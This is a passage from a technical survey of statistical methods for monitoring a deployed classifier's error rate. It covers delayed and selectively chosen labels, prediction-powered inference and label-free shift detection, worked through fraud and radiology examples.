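The sequential test also had misses at longer horizons. For the US no-change forecast, its evidence weakened as the horizon grew, while the conventional p-values were between 0.001 and 0.005. Some of that difference may arise because the conventional test assumes independent observations. Year-ahead inflation forecasts made a month apart overlap heavily, so its p-values may be too small. But the sequential test also had little data. The euro-area record contains 175 forecasts, so each subsequence at a 12-month horizon has at most 15.

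### When mistakes come to light first

Splitting the stream does not help if the delay depends on whether the prediction was right. Suppose a fraud model handles 100 payments a day and gets 10% of them wrong, which is acceptable. Customers report its mistakes after seven days. The bank counts a prediction as correct only after 30 days without a complaint.

If the bank processes labels in the order they arrive, the first labels all mark mistakes by the model. Eight mistakes in a row raise the evidence to 1.5^8 ≈ 25.6, so the alarm sounds on the first day labels arrive. A model with a 1% error rate would also set it off, about a week later, because the bank cannot confirm any correct predictions until day 30.

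Waiting until both kinds of label arrive regularly does not solve the problem, because a change in traffic can still distort the apparent error rate. With steady traffic, the bank receives ten mistakes and 90 correct predictions a day, which gives the correct error rate of 10%. If traffic doubles, the additional mistakes arrive more than three weeks before the additional correct predictions. During those weeks, the bank receives 20 mistakes and 90 correct predictions a day, an apparent error rate of 18%. Each of these days multiplies the evidence by about 19, although the model has not changed.

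The bias can also hide a decline. Suppose a model's error rate is 15%, and the team has received labels for 60% of its correct predictions but only 30% of its mistakes. The error rate among the labelled cases is then

(0.15 × 0.30) / (0.15 × 0.30 + 0.85 × 0.60) ≈ 8.1%.

This is below the tolerated 10%, so the evidence shrinks. This could happen to a lender if some borrowers repay early while defaults take months to emerge.

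### Waiting for complete cohorts

One solution is to group cases into cohorts by the date of the prediction, such as one cohort per day, rather than by the date of the label. The bank waits until the 30-day complaint period has ended for everyone in a cohort, then processes the cases in the order in which the model made the predictions. The test then includes every case, so it no longer matters which labels arrived first. However, the wait delays detection. If the error rate jumps to 15%, the test needs about 245 cases, or two and a half days of traffic, but the alarm comes only after about 33 days.

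The bank can often raise the alarm sooner, without weakening the guarantee, if it uses a fixed design error and provisionally counts every unresolved case as correct. If one of these cases later turns out to be a mistake, the evidence can only rise. So if the provisional evidence for the first n cases has reached 20, the final evidence for those cases will be at least 20. The bank can check this for every n and raise the alarm as soon as the provisional evidence reaches 20 for any of them. Since customers report mistakes after seven days, the alarm would come after about 10 days instead of 33. This method doesn't bring the alarm forward when mistakes are the last labels to arrive.

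The same reasoning covers labels that never arrive. Counting those cases as correct keeps the false-alarm guarantee but reduces power. If a third of all mistakes are never labeled, an error rate of 15% looks like 10%, and the evidence does not grow. To show that the error rate is low, the team must instead count missing labels as mistakes.

### Choosing which cases to label

When the team pays for labels, it can choose which cases to check. A hospital might send its radiologists mostly the scans on which the model is least certain. The model probably makes more mistakes than average on these scans, so its raw error rate on them would overstate its overall error rate. Xu and colleagues correct for this by choosing cases at random with known probabilities and reweighting the results.

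For each case, the team sets a labelling probability π before it sees the label. If it labels the case, it divides the loss z by π, so a mistake found with a probability of 10% counts ten times. If it does not label the case, the loss counts as 0. On average, the reweighted loss equals the true loss. For an alarm about excessive risk, the betting factor becomes

1 + λ(Lz/π − ε),

where L is 1 for a labelled case and 0 otherwise.

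Suppose a fifth of the scans are doubtful, and the model gets 34% of them wrong, compared with 4% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 10%. The hospital labels 30% of the doubtful scans and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 scans, it labels 140 and finds on average 23.6 mistakes, an apparent error rate of 17%. Reweighting divides each group's mistakes by the fraction of that group labeled, which gives 20.4/0.3 + 3.2/0.1 = 100 mistakes per 1,000 scans, matching the true rate of 10%.

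Xu and colleagues derive labelling probabilities that maximise a lower bound on the growth rate for a given labelling budget. Without a prediction of the loss, the best probability is proportional to the square root of the expected squared loss, which for right-or-wrong labels is the square root of the chance of a mistake. In the example, this makes doubtful scans about three times as likely to be labelled as the others, as they are at the hospital.

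If both error rates rise by half, the overall rate becomes 15%. With the best fixed bet, λ ≈ 0.105, the hospital needs about 1,370 scans and 190 labels to detect the change, compared with about 245 labels if it labels scans at random. The bet is much smaller than the usual 0.556 because reweighted losses vary more and the test now bets on every scan, labelled or not.

The limits on the bet depend on the purpose of the test. Reweighting makes mistakes count for more, which only raises the evidence in an alarm for excessive risk, so λ can still be as high as 1/ε. Xu and colleagues test in the other direction, to certify that the risk is low. There, one heavily weighted mistake could make the factor negative, so λ can be at most

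1 / (1/π_min − ε),

where π_min is the smallest labelling probability. With ε = 10%, the maximum falls from 1.11 when the team labels everything to 0.101 when π_min is 10%. At the maximum bet, a certificate then takes 299 cases without a labelled mistake, instead of 29. If the team labels every case with a probability of 10%, those 299 cases involve about 30 labels, so labelling at random saves almost nothing.

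In experiments on simulated data and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Xu and colleagues looked for the least cautious model setting that they could certify as safe. They allowed labels for 30% of cases on average. For the same number of labels, they found better settings when they based each case's probability of being labelled on the classifier's uncertainty than when they labelled every case or chose 30% at random. They do not report a percentage of labels saved. Their method also used the model's predictions of each loss, a technique covered in the next section, so the results do not isolate the benefit of choosing cases well.

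Reweighting cannot by itself fix the fraud example because it requires known probabilities, and the bank does not know how likely each mistake is to be reported by a given date. If the bank estimates that probability badly, the reweighted error rate will be biased. If a team sets the probability to zero for any group, an alarm for excessive risk will miss all mistakes in that group, and a certificate of low risk will no longer have a valid guarantee.

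### Delayed outcomes in randomised experiments

If a team compares two models by randomly assigning each case to one of them, the early comparison is unfair when one model's mistakes are discovered sooner. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) studies this problem for experiments in which people or devices join over time and the treatment can affect both an outcome and its timing.

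Their target is the total that would have been recorded by a given date if every unit so far had received the treatment, minus the corresponding total for the control. This avoids predicting outcomes that have not yet occurred. For two models, the target could be the difference in mistakes confirmed by today.

The usual betting argument does not apply directly to this difference because, as Lindon and Kallus prove, its estimation error is not in general a martingale, however one orders the information. Random assignment links the two groups, but their outcomes arrive on different schedules. Each group's error is a martingale on its own schedule, so Lindon and Kallus construct a 97.5% confidence sequence for each group and combine them into a 95% confidence sequence for the difference. The guarantee is asymptotic (it becomes accurate as data accumulate), whereas the betting tests have exact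 guarantees.

In a simulation with 500 units, the treatment produced earlier but smaller rewards, so it looked better at first and worse later. Over 200 random assignments, the confidence sequence contained the true difference at all times in 99% of runs. In a software release where half the devices received the new version, the test detected an increase in crashes almost immediately, even though memory leaks can take minutes or hours to crash a device.

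Two models can have different numbers of confirmed mistakes to date even if their eventual error rates are the same. Suppose each model handles 100 cases a day and gets 10% wrong, but customers report one model's mistakes after 7 days and the other's after 14. After 30 days, the first model has 230 confirmed mistakes and the second has 160. The gap of 70 is accurate as a count to date, but it comes entirely from the difference in reporting delay, and it persists for as long as the experiment runs. To compare the error rates, the team has to follow every case for the same length of time, for example by counting only cases at least 14 days old.

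## Correcting predicted labels with a few true ones

In the hospital from the first section, a radiologist reads forty scans a week while the classifier reads four thousand. The tests described so far use only the forty. A second model could predict labels for the rest, but a team that treated these predicted labels as true would mistake the second model's errors for the classifier's. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the predicted labels and corrects their bias with the few true ones. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, with guarantees that need no assumptions about the model that predicts the labels.

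### How the correction works

The second model labels every scan, including the forty that the radiologist has read. Whenever its label differs from the classifier's, the team counts an apparent mistake. The share of apparent mistakes among the scans the radiologist hasn't read is a first, possibly biased, estimate of the error rate. On the forty scans the radiologist has read, the team knows both the true and the apparent error rate, and it adds the true rate minus the apparent rate to the first estimate.

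Suppose the classifier's error rate is 15%, but the forty labelled scans happen to contain 9 mistakes, or 22.5%. A good second model also reports 9 mistakes among the forty (though not all the same ones), and 650 among 4,000 unlabelled scans, or 16.25%. The corrected estimate is

16.25% + (22.5% − 22.5%) = 16.25%.

This is much closer to the truth than 22.5%. The second model flagged more apparent mistakes among the labelled scans than elsewhere, which suggests those forty were unusually hard.

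Now suppose the second model is so poor that it flags a mistake on every scan. The estimate becomes 100% + (22.5% − 100%) = 22.5%, the same as from the labels alone. The correction has removed the second model's bias, but the unlabelled scans have contributed nothing. The estimate is unbiased in general because the apparent error rate is, on average, the same among labelled and unlabelled scans, so it cancels and leaves the true error rate.

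A second model that guesses at random does some harm, because its guesses on the forty labelled scans add noise. The team can limit this with a reliance parameter η, which scales the contribution of the predictions. Write z for the true loss on a case and u for the loss according to the second model. The estimate is then

w = (average z, labelled) + η × (average u, unlabelled − average u, labelled).

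With η = 0 the team ignores the predictions, and with η = 1 it gets the estimate above. Any η keeps the estimate unbiased if the team fixes it before seeing the data to which it applies. For n labelled and N unlabelled cases, the variance is smallest at

η = Cov(z, u) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(u)).

At this value, the variance is 1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N) times the variance with labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the true and the predicted loss. The next table applies these formulas to three invented second models, with an error rate of 15% and 100 unlabelled cases per label. The last two columns give the variance as a percentage of the variance with labels alone.

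| Second model | Mistakes it reports | Correct predictions it reports as mistakes | Best η | Variance, best η | Variance, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 5% | 0.70 | 48% | 58% |
| Weak | 50% | 20% | 0.20 | 94% | 187% |
| Random | 15% | 15% | 0 | 100% | 201% |

The good model makes each label worth about two. The weak one is nearly useless even at the best η, and trusting it fully almost doubles the variance. Because the saving depends on the square of the correlation, a correlation of 0.7 halves the variance but one of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* likewise notes that PPI helps mainly when unlabelled cases are plentiful and the predictions fairly accurate. (The next section covers that paper's own statistic, which bets on the predictions themselves.)

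The best η depends on quantities the team doesn't know, so the team has to estimate them from earlier batches. GLIDE uses η = 1 for the first batch, when there are no earlier data, and afterwards clips the estimated η to a fixed range.

PPI needs the labelled and unlabelled cases to come from the same distribution. Suppose the hospital sends its radiologist only doubtful scans, on which the classifier is wrong 34% of the time, although its overall error rate is 10%. With the second model that reports a mistake everywhere, the estimate would be 34% on average. A better second model would reduce this bias, but the team could not tell by how much. Late labels cause a similar problem if the team compares last month's labelled cases with this week's unlabelled ones. It should pair labels with unlabelled cases from the same period, so PPI reduces the number of labels needed but not the wait for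 them. The distribution may still change between periods.

### Betting on the corrected estimate

To test whether the risk is at most ε, the team puts the corrected estimate in place of the loss in the betting factor:

1 + λ(w − ε).

Conditional on past data, the expected value of w equals the current risk, so the product over successive batches keeps the 5% guarantee however bad the second model is.

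The price is a wider range. A loss lies between 0 and 1, but w can lie anywhere between −η and 1 + η. It is lowest when the classifier is right on all the labelled cases, the second model reports mistakes on all of them, and it reports none among the unlabelled ones. To keep the factor non-negative even then, λ can be at most

1 / (ε + η).

With ε = 10%, the limit falls from 10 to 1.25 at η = 0.7, and to 0.91 at η = 1.

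This limit matters little if the team bets on one label at a time. With the good second model from the table, 100 unlabelled scans per label and η = 0.7, the best bet is about 0.74, well within the limit. The test then needs about 150 labels to detect a 15% error rate, instead of 245. With the weak model, it needs about 235.

If the team placed a single bet on each week's forty labels, the test would need about 50 weeks, or 2,000 labels. The average of forty labels varies so little that the ideal bet would be about 12, but the limit is still 1.25. The team should instead place forty bets a week, each using one labelled scan and its own 100 unlabelled scans. It must not use the same unlabelled scans for several bets, because the first bet would then reveal something about the next.

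### Prediction-powered e-values

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, correct the payout instead of the loss. Their method therefore also works for tests that are not about an average, provided that the payouts are bounded. As in the method of Xu and colleagues, the team labels each case at random with a known probability π. If it does not label the case, it uses the payout e(u) for the predicted loss. If it does, it uses

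[e(z) − (1 − π) × e(u)] / π.

These two payouts, weighted by their probabilities 1 − π and π, average to e(z), the payout the team would have received with a label, so a fair bet remains fair.

The second expression can be negative when the true payout is low and the predicted one is high. To prevent this, π must be at least 1 − a/b, where a and b are the lowest and highest possible payouts. For the ticket in the running example, which pays 17/18 or 1.5, π must be at least 37%. A team that wants to label only 1% of cases must reduce its bet from λ = 0.556 to at most 0.0101.

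These tiny bets can still work because the team now bets on every case. With the good second model and 1% of cases labelled, the test needs about 21,500 cases and 215 labels, compared with 245 labels without the predictions. Most of the gain is lost because a yes-or-no prediction amounts to full reliance (η = 1). If the second model predicted the probability of a mistake (74% for the scans it reports and 4% for the others), the test would again need only about 150 labels.

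Csillag and colleagues prove that labelling only some cases, rather than all of them, lowers the growth rate by at most a constant times the average prediction error. Both rates are for the same bets, so the comparison leaves out what the team loses by keeping its bets small. The proof also requires π to exceed its minimum by some margin.

One experiment tested the method on a model that predicts the type of forest cover from mapping data. The null hypothesis was that the error rate never exceeded the validation error by more than a tolerance. The researchers labelled 0.5% of cases, and a second model, updated after each new label, predicted whether the first was wrong. To imitate drift, they corrupted more and more of the true labels over time. The prediction-powered test raised the alarm far sooner than a test on the same labels alone. A version that chose the labelling probability for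 each case was slightly faster still but used slightly more labels. A test that treated predicted losses as true ones raised a false alarm, before the error rate had exceeded its limit. Without corruption, none of the tests raised an alarm.

The method works with any bounded e-value, so Csillag and colleagues also used it to infer which variables in a simulated system affect which others. With 10% of the costly data, they found no links when they tested the labelled cases alone, but with the prediction-powered version they found as many as with the complete data.

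### Using prior trust in the predictions

Before collecting any labels, a team may have good reason to believe that its second model is accurate. *Anytime-valid, Bayes-assisted, Prediction-Powered Inference* (Kilian, Cortinovis and Caron, 2025) uses this belief to narrow a confidence sequence. It places a zero-centred prior on the correction, which is the average difference between true and predicted values. The interval is narrower than it would be without the prior if the correction is small and wider if it is large, but the coverage guarantee holds in both cases.

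In simulations with different amounts of prediction bias, the prior helped when the bias was small and hurt when it was large. A normal prior did the most harm under a large bias, and priors with heavier tails did less. On real data about flights, forests and galaxies, where the predictions were good, the prior narrowed the intervals at moderate numbers of labels. On a genetics dataset with poorer predictions, the intervals were wider with the prior than with PPI alone.

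The guarantee is only asymptotic, and the proofs assume that all cases come from one unchanging distribution. In most of the experiments, Kilian and colleagues began counting errors at the fortieth label, which would be a week of labels at the hospital. Their method suits a team that wants to measure a stable error rate and has a large pool of unlabelled cases. The betting tests above are safer for an alarm about a changing model. Csillag and colleagues' method is exact, but it needs every case to have a known, positive chance of being labelled, so it can't be used with a fixed unlabelled pool followed by a stream of labelled cases.

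### How much sooner does the alarm come?

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* applies PPI to the running risk, which is the average risk since deployment. It keeps the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas but uses corrected estimates to compute the bounds on both the running risk and the original risk. It sets η from a sliding window of earlier steps.

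The lower bound requires values between 0 and 1, so the method rescales the range from −η to 1 + η to fit that interval. This divides any excess risk by 1 + 2η, so the alarm comes sooner only if the predictions reduce the variance enough to compensate. In the running example, with a fixed 10% limit and the good second model, the paper's approximation for a model that is bad from the start implies that the labels needed fall from about 380 to 320. This is a reduction of about a sixth, compared with almost two fifths for the direct bet on w.

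The experiments used one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. They allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, with 20% for the deployment data and 5% for the original risk. That total is five times the level in the running example, and a stricter level would delay every method's alarms.

In the first experiment, a classifier sorted increasingly noisy images, and a larger network supplied the predicted labels. The true running risk crossed its limit at step 600. Prediction-powered monitoring raised the alarm at about step 760, and monitoring with true labels alone at about step 800. When the classifier supplied its own predicted labels and the loss measured how far its stated probabilities were from the truth, the alarms came at about steps 760 and 790, respectively.

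The second experiment monitored a small language model that answered multiple-choice and similar questions. From step 200 on, the researchers mixed in questions that a larger model had got wrong. The risk crossed its limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with predictions and 530 without. They then repeated the test with five different language models as the source of predicted labels, first with η fixed at 1 and then with η adapted to past data:

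| Source of predicted labels | Average alarm step, η = 1 | Average alarm step, adaptive η | Delay after step 280, adaptive η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 | 229 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 | 218 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 | 197 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 | 192 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 | 170 |

With labels alone, the delay was about 250 steps. Adding the weakest model's predictions hardly shortened it at η = 1 and saved about 20 steps with adaptive η. GPT-4.1, the strongest model, saved about 80 steps, nearly a third. Switching from the weakest model to the strongest helped more than adapting η, which saved 11 to 21 steps. Adaptive η is mainly a safeguard against inaccurate predictions. In a further test on images with an inaccurate second model, it performed about as well as labels alone, while fixed η could be slower.

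These gains are modest, since the team still waits through most of the original delay, partly because the running risk itself responds slowly after a good start. At one label per step, the typical saving of 30 or 40 steps also saves 30 or 40 labels, but it requires 16 automatic predictions per step. That is worthwhile if a radiologist must provide each label and a prediction costs a fraction of a cent. All five language models date from 2024 or 2025, so a current one might save more.

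### Monitoring without any labels

If no labels arrive after deployment, the team can't correct the predictions and has to make assumptions about them. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model on held-back labelled cases to predict the classifier's loss. They flag a case as a probable mistake when its predicted loss exceeds a chosen cut-off, and monitor the share of flagged cases.

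Some flags are false, so the team subtracts the share of false flags it measured before release. The result is a lower bound on the true error rate as long as false flags have not become more common since then, which the team assumes instead of checking with labels.

Suppose the original error rate was 10%, and the second model flags 80% of mistakes and 5% of correct predictions. False flags then make up 4.5% of all cases. If the error rate rises to 15%, the flagged share rises to 16.25%, and the lower bound is 16.25% − 4.5% = 11.75%. The error rate has risen by 5 percentage points, but the lower bound is only 1.75 points above the original rate, so the monitor will probably never raise the alarm if the tolerance is larger than that. Amoukou and colleagues also propose a more powerful test that compares only the correctly flagged mistakes before and after release.

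The assumption can fail. For example, a new scanner might produce slightly different images, so that the second model flags 12% of correct predictions instead of 5%, even though the classifier is as good as before. The lower bound would rise to 14.3%, and the team would eventually get a false alarm. Conversely, if radiologists begin to count a new kind of lesion as a tumour, the classifier's error rate rises although the scans look the same. This is a concept shift, a change in the outcomes for given inputs. It leaves the flagged share unchanged, and no monitor that uses only the inputs can detect it.

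Amoukou and colleagues tested their more powerful version on US census data. They trained a model on each state's 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then used it in the other states and in years up to 2018. The monitor raised an alarm for 48% of the shifts that increased the error rate, and about 2% of its alarms were false. A test that simply substituted predicted losses for true ones detected 1% of the harmful shifts. The experiment counted any increase in error as harmful, however small, which makes the monitor's misses less serious. In four other datasets with artificial shifts, a shift counted as harmful only if the same test detected it using true losses. The monitor detected 83% of these harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false.

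*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* replaces the separate error model with the classifier's own uncertainty, 1 minus its highest class probability. Its assumption is weaker because it allows false flags to become more common after release, as long as the increase does not exceed the share of cases that are unflagged mistakes. In experiments with portraits, satellite images and corrupted photographs, this assumption mostly held after an initial period, but it failed throughout for an unadapted classifier on the most heavily corrupted photographs.

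The monitor also missed severe shifts when the classifier adapted only its last layer to new data. This adaptation rescaled the classifier's outputs and initially made its uncertainty nearly the same for all images, so uncertainty no longer separated mistakes from correct predictions. Replacing uncertainty with the distance between an image's features and the nearest class's typical features gave a tighter bound. In the noisy-image experiment above, where the risk crossed its limit at step 600, the label-free monitor raised no alarm during the period studied.

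A team needs labelled cases to check either assumption after deployment. If it can get even a few, chosen at random, it can use a prediction-powered test, which requires neither assumption. A label-free alarm is still useful as a reason to collect more labels.

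## Evidence from predictions compared with simulated null data

Prediction-powered tests use predicted labels to sharpen an estimate of the error rate, then bet on that estimate. A team can also bet on the predictions themselves by checking whether they contain more mistakes than they would if the model were still acceptable. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, by Yaniv Tenzer, Elad Tolochinsky and Yaniv Romano, does this with an "imputed" e-statistic, which fills in the missing labels. The predictions need not be accurate, because the team compares them with predictions made in the same way on simulated data. But the team must be able to simulate data from an acceptable model, and must assume something about how the real data can change.

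### Scoring a batch against simulated batches

For monitoring, let Y be 1 if the classifier made a mistake and 0 if it was right. Let X be a warning flag that the team has for every scan, such as one for low classifier confidence. Suppose 65% of mistakes and 35% of correct predictions have the flag, the rates that Tenzer and colleagues use in their simulations of a weak signal. If the error rate is 10%, the flag appears on 38% of all scans. The null distribution is the joint distribution of flags and mistakes with these flag rates and an error rate of exactly 10%.

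Each week, the team does the following:

1. It fits a small model to the week's labelled scans, to predict from the flag whether the classifier made a mistake.
2. It applies this model to the week's unlabelled scans and gives the predictions a score K, which rises with the number of predicted mistakes.
3. It simulates M datasets from the null distribution, each as large as the real one, and repeats the first two steps on each, fitting a new model every time.
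4. It divides the observed score by the average of all M + 1 scores.

If K0 is the observed score and K1 to KM are the simulated ones, the e-value is

e = (M + 1) × K0 / (K0 + K1 + … + KM).

In the experiments, the score K is the sum of exp(γ × predicted label) over the unlabelled cases, so a predicted mistake adds exp(γ) and any other case adds 1. γ acts as the size of the bet. At γ = 0, all scores are equal and the evidence never changes. The team may change γ from week to week if it uses only past data to choose it.

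Suppose the hospital has 40 labelled and 100 unlabelled scans a week, M is 3, and γ is ln 2, so that a predicted mistake adds 2. The small model uses Bayes' rule to combine the share of mistakes in the labelled batch with the known flag rates, and predicts a mistake when the probability exceeds 15%. With a cut-off of 50%, it would almost never predict a mistake, and nearly all scores would be the same. With the 15% cut-off, it predicts no mistakes if the labelled batch contains fewer than 4, a mistake on every flagged scan if the batch contains 4 to 9, and a mistake on every scan if it contains 10 or more.

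| Dataset | Mistakes in 40 labelled | Flags in 100 unlabelled | Predicted mistakes | Score K | K / average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 6 | 42 | 42 | 142 | 1.09 |
| Simulated 1 | 4 | 38 | 38 | 138 | 1.06 |
| Simulated 2 | 3 | 36 | 0 | 100 | 0.77 |
| Simulated 3 | 5 | 40 | 40 | 140 | 1.08 |

The average score is 130, so the week multiplies the evidence by 142/130, or about 1.09.

### Why the bet is fair

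The last column of the table shows the ratio for each dataset if it were the observed one. These ratios always add up to M + 1, here 4, because their numerators add up to the sum in the denominator. If the null hypothesis is true, the observed dataset is one more draw from the distribution that produced the simulated ones. The datasets are then exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution, so all M + 1 ratios have the same expected value. That value is 1 because the ratios add up to M + 1.

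The argument works for any M, any batch size and any positive score, however bad the small model is. If the team simulates new datasets every week, the argument also holds conditional on the past, so the weekly results are sequential e-values and their product is an e-process. For yes-or-no data, Tenzer and colleagues extend the proof to the null hypothesis "at most 10%". The team still simulates at exactly 10%, and a lower true error rate can only reduce the expected e-value.

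The observed score has to be part of the average. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X*, which inspired the construction, shows that dividing by the simulated scores alone gives an expected value above 1 unless the score is constant. Suppose M is 1 and every score is either 100 or 140, with equal probability. The ratio K0/K1 then averages 1.029. Over 100 weeks, the expected evidence against an acceptable model would grow to about 17. If the team can calculate the expected score under the null distribution exactly, it needs no simulation and can use K0/E[K]. (The formula printed in the paper omits K from this denominator.)

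The imputed e-statistic is a soft-rank e-value. An ordinary Monte Carlo test ranks the observed score among the simulated ones, and its p-value is the share of all M + 1 scores that are at least as high as the observed score (1/4 in the table). A soft-rank e-value replaces each yes-or-no comparison with a ratio of scores. Its reciprocal, 0.92 in the table, is never smaller than the p-value, which is at least 1/(M + 1), so a single week can multiply the evidence by at most M + 1.

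*Besag-Clifford e-values for unnormalized testing* (Dombowsky, Engelhardt and Ramdas, 2026) proves that if the score is proportional to the likelihood ratio and the simulated datasets are independent, the soft-rank e-value approaches that likelihood ratio as M grows. For two exact hypotheses, no e-value has a higher growth rate than the likelihood ratio. The score K above adds the contributions of the unlabelled cases, whereas a likelihood ratio multiplies them. Increasing the number of unlabelled scans, N, from 100 to 4,000 therefore makes K/N steadier but does not multiply the evidence.

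Computation limits M, since each step requires fitting M + 1 models. Tenzer and colleagues used M = 128 in their simulations, although power improved little beyond M = 32. In an experiment on census data, they set M to 2 and used TabPFN, a pretrained model that takes the labelled batch as part of its input and so needs no new fitting.

### What label shift and concept shift allow

A high score is evidence that flags and mistakes no longer follow the null distribution. A higher error rate is only one possible reason, and the team needs an assumption to rule out the others.

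Under label shift, the frequency of Y can change but the distribution of X given Y stays fixed. The joint distribution is P(Y) × P(X given Y), so any change in it must come from P(Y). In the hospital, the flag still appears on 65% of mistakes and 35% of correct predictions. Evidence against the null distribution is therefore evidence about the error rate.

Under concept shift, the distribution of X stays fixed, but the distribution of Y given X can change. The joint distribution is P(X) × P(Y given X), so evidence against the null distribution is evidence about P(Y given X). Under the null, the classifier is wrong on 17.1% of flagged scans and 5.6% of the others. An alarm would mean that at least one of these rates has risen.

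The choice matters when the mix of patients changes. Suppose difficult cases become more common, so that 60% of scans have the flag instead of 38%, but the classifier is as good as before on both flagged and unflagged scans. The overall error rate rises to 12.5%. An alarm would be correct if the team only wanted to know whether more than 10% of predictions were wrong, but a team that had assumed concept shift would wrongly conclude that the classifier had become worse on one of the two groups.

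Since inputs alone cannot reveal a concept shift, as the previous section explained, all the evidence then has to come from the labelled scans.

### How much power the theorems guarantee

Tenzer and colleagues prove two power theorems for yes-or-no data. Under label shift, with a cut-off rule like the one above, the expected e-value is above 1 whenever the error rate is above the null rate, as long as the flag is more common on mistakes than on correct predictions. A higher error rate puts more mistakes in the labelled batch and more flags among the unlabelled scans, and both tend to increase the number of predicted mistakes. The observed score therefore tends to be higher than the simulated ones, which pushes the expected ratio of each simulated dataset below 1. The ratios still add up to M + 1, so the expected ratio of the observed dataset must be above 1.

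For concept shift, the small model predicts mistakes at random, with the probability it estimated for each flag value. The theorem then requires the error rate to rise for at least one flag value and fall for none. In a simulation with two equally common groups, one group's error rate rose by two percentage points and the other's fell by two. A score that counts predicted mistakes is poorly suited to detecting this change, because their total stays the same. The test performed poorly, as did the methods it was compared with.

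Neither theorem shows that the evidence grows, because the growth rate can be negative even when the mean is above 1. The paper leaves the growth rate and the expected time to an alarm as open problems.

In the hospital example, with many simulated datasets and a true error rate of 15%, the average weekly factor is 1.13 and its average logarithm is about 0.11, so the alarm takes about 27 weeks. With a much larger γ, at which a predicted mistake adds about 12 to the score instead of 2, it takes about 11 weeks. The ordinary likelihood-ratio test, which uses only the 40 weekly labels, takes about six weeks.

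The imputed e-statistic is slower here because the small model discards most of the information in the labels, keeping only whether the batch contains fewer than 4 mistakes, 4 to 9, or at least 10. A different cut-off or a better flag would help, so this example does not show that the method is slower in general, only that the theorems allow a test with "non-trivial power" to be slower than one that ignores the unlabelled scans. The paper's own experiments, covered in the next section, mostly use the statistic together with other tests.

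### When the warning flag changes

Under label shift, even a weak flag contains a lot of information if there are enough unlabelled scans. The flag rate determines the error rate:

error rate = (flag rate − 35%) / (65% − 35%).

If the error rate rises from 10% to 15%, the flag rate rises from 38% to 39.5%. A likelihood-ratio test on the flags alone would need about 6,300 unlabelled scans to detect this. At 4,000 scans a week, that takes less than two weeks, compared with six weeks for the labelled scans. Almost all of this gain comes from assuming label shift, because prediction-powered inference, which does not assume it, would reduce the variance by only about 3% with the same flag.

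The new scanner that misled the label-free monitor in the previous section would mislead this test too. If the scanner raises the share of correct predictions that are flagged from 35% to 36.7% while the error rate stays at 10%, the flag rate again rises from 38% to 39.5%. No number of unlabelled scans can distinguish this rise from one caused by a real decline in accuracy.

The change affects the imputed e-statistic less because its predictions also depend on the labelled batch, but it still pushes the expected value above 1. In the worked example, the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm rises from 5% to about 22%. With the larger γ, which gives more weight to the labels, it rises to about 7%.

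To check the label-shift assumption, the team would have to measure how often the flag appears on correct predictions, which requires labels. Distinguishing 36.7% from 35% by two standard errors would take about 3,300 labeled, correctly classified scans, or about 21 months of collection at 36 a week. Testing the error rate directly takes about 245 labels, so a team with enough labels to check label shift this precisely would not need to assume it.

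When a flag better separates mistakes from correct predictions, it takes a larger rise in false flags to look like a decline in accuracy. If the flag marks 90% of mistakes and 20% of correct predictions, the same decline raises the flag rate by 3.5 percentage points instead of 1.5. Without a decline, false flags would have to rise from 20% to 23.9% of correct predictions to produce that increase.

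Amoukou and colleagues tested how stable such flags are on four datasets by training models that did badly on certain groups and then gradually adding those groups to the data. Before the shift, they chose cut-offs so that fewer than 20% of flags were false. Afterwards, the share was almost always below 25%, although it sometimes reached 40%, and the flags still caught between 40% and 90% of the large errors. This stability is encouraging for their method, but it does not establish label shift. If mistakes became more common and the flag worked exactly as before, as it would under label shift, the share of false flags should fall.

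*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) uses label shift in a way that depends less on the flag. The team specifies a shift in advance, for example from a 10% error rate to 15%, and adjusts the predicted probability of a mistake on each scan to match. The team then bets on the true labels, using the likelihood ratio of the adjusted to the unadjusted probabilities. In the hospital example, the ratio is 24.7/17.1, or about 1.44, for a mistake on a flagged scan and about 1.54 for a mistake on an unflagged scan.

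With the new scanner, the average factor in this test is 0.999, so the extra false flags cause no excess false alarms. But the test doesn't use unlabelled scans and needs about 255 labels, slightly more than the ordinary likelihood-ratio test. Choi designed it to confirm a proposed correction, not to save labels. An alarm supports the corrected predictions over the original ones but doesn't show that the correction is the right size. The test's guarantee is exact only if the original probabilities are calibrated.

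### Simulating from an estimated null distribution

The team can choose the 10% limit but must estimate the 65% and 35% flag rates from earlier labelled cases. Any error in these estimates affects every simulated dataset.

Dombowsky and colleagues calculate what happens when the simulated datasets come from the wrong distribution and the score is proportional to the likelihood ratio. As M grows, the e-value approaches the likelihood ratio divided by its average under that wrong distribution. If this average is 0.99 instead of 1, every e-value is about 1% too high, and after 500 steps the expected evidence against an acceptable model is about 150.

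Tenzer and colleagues limit the damage using the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. One such event is "the alarm sounds by step t". If the estimated null distribution were correct, Ville's inequality would limit its probability to α. Under the true null distribution, the probability can be higher by at most the distance between the two:

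P(false alarm by step t) ≤ α + d,

where d is the total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions of all the data up to step t. This result is for the version that divides by the expected score under the estimated distribution.

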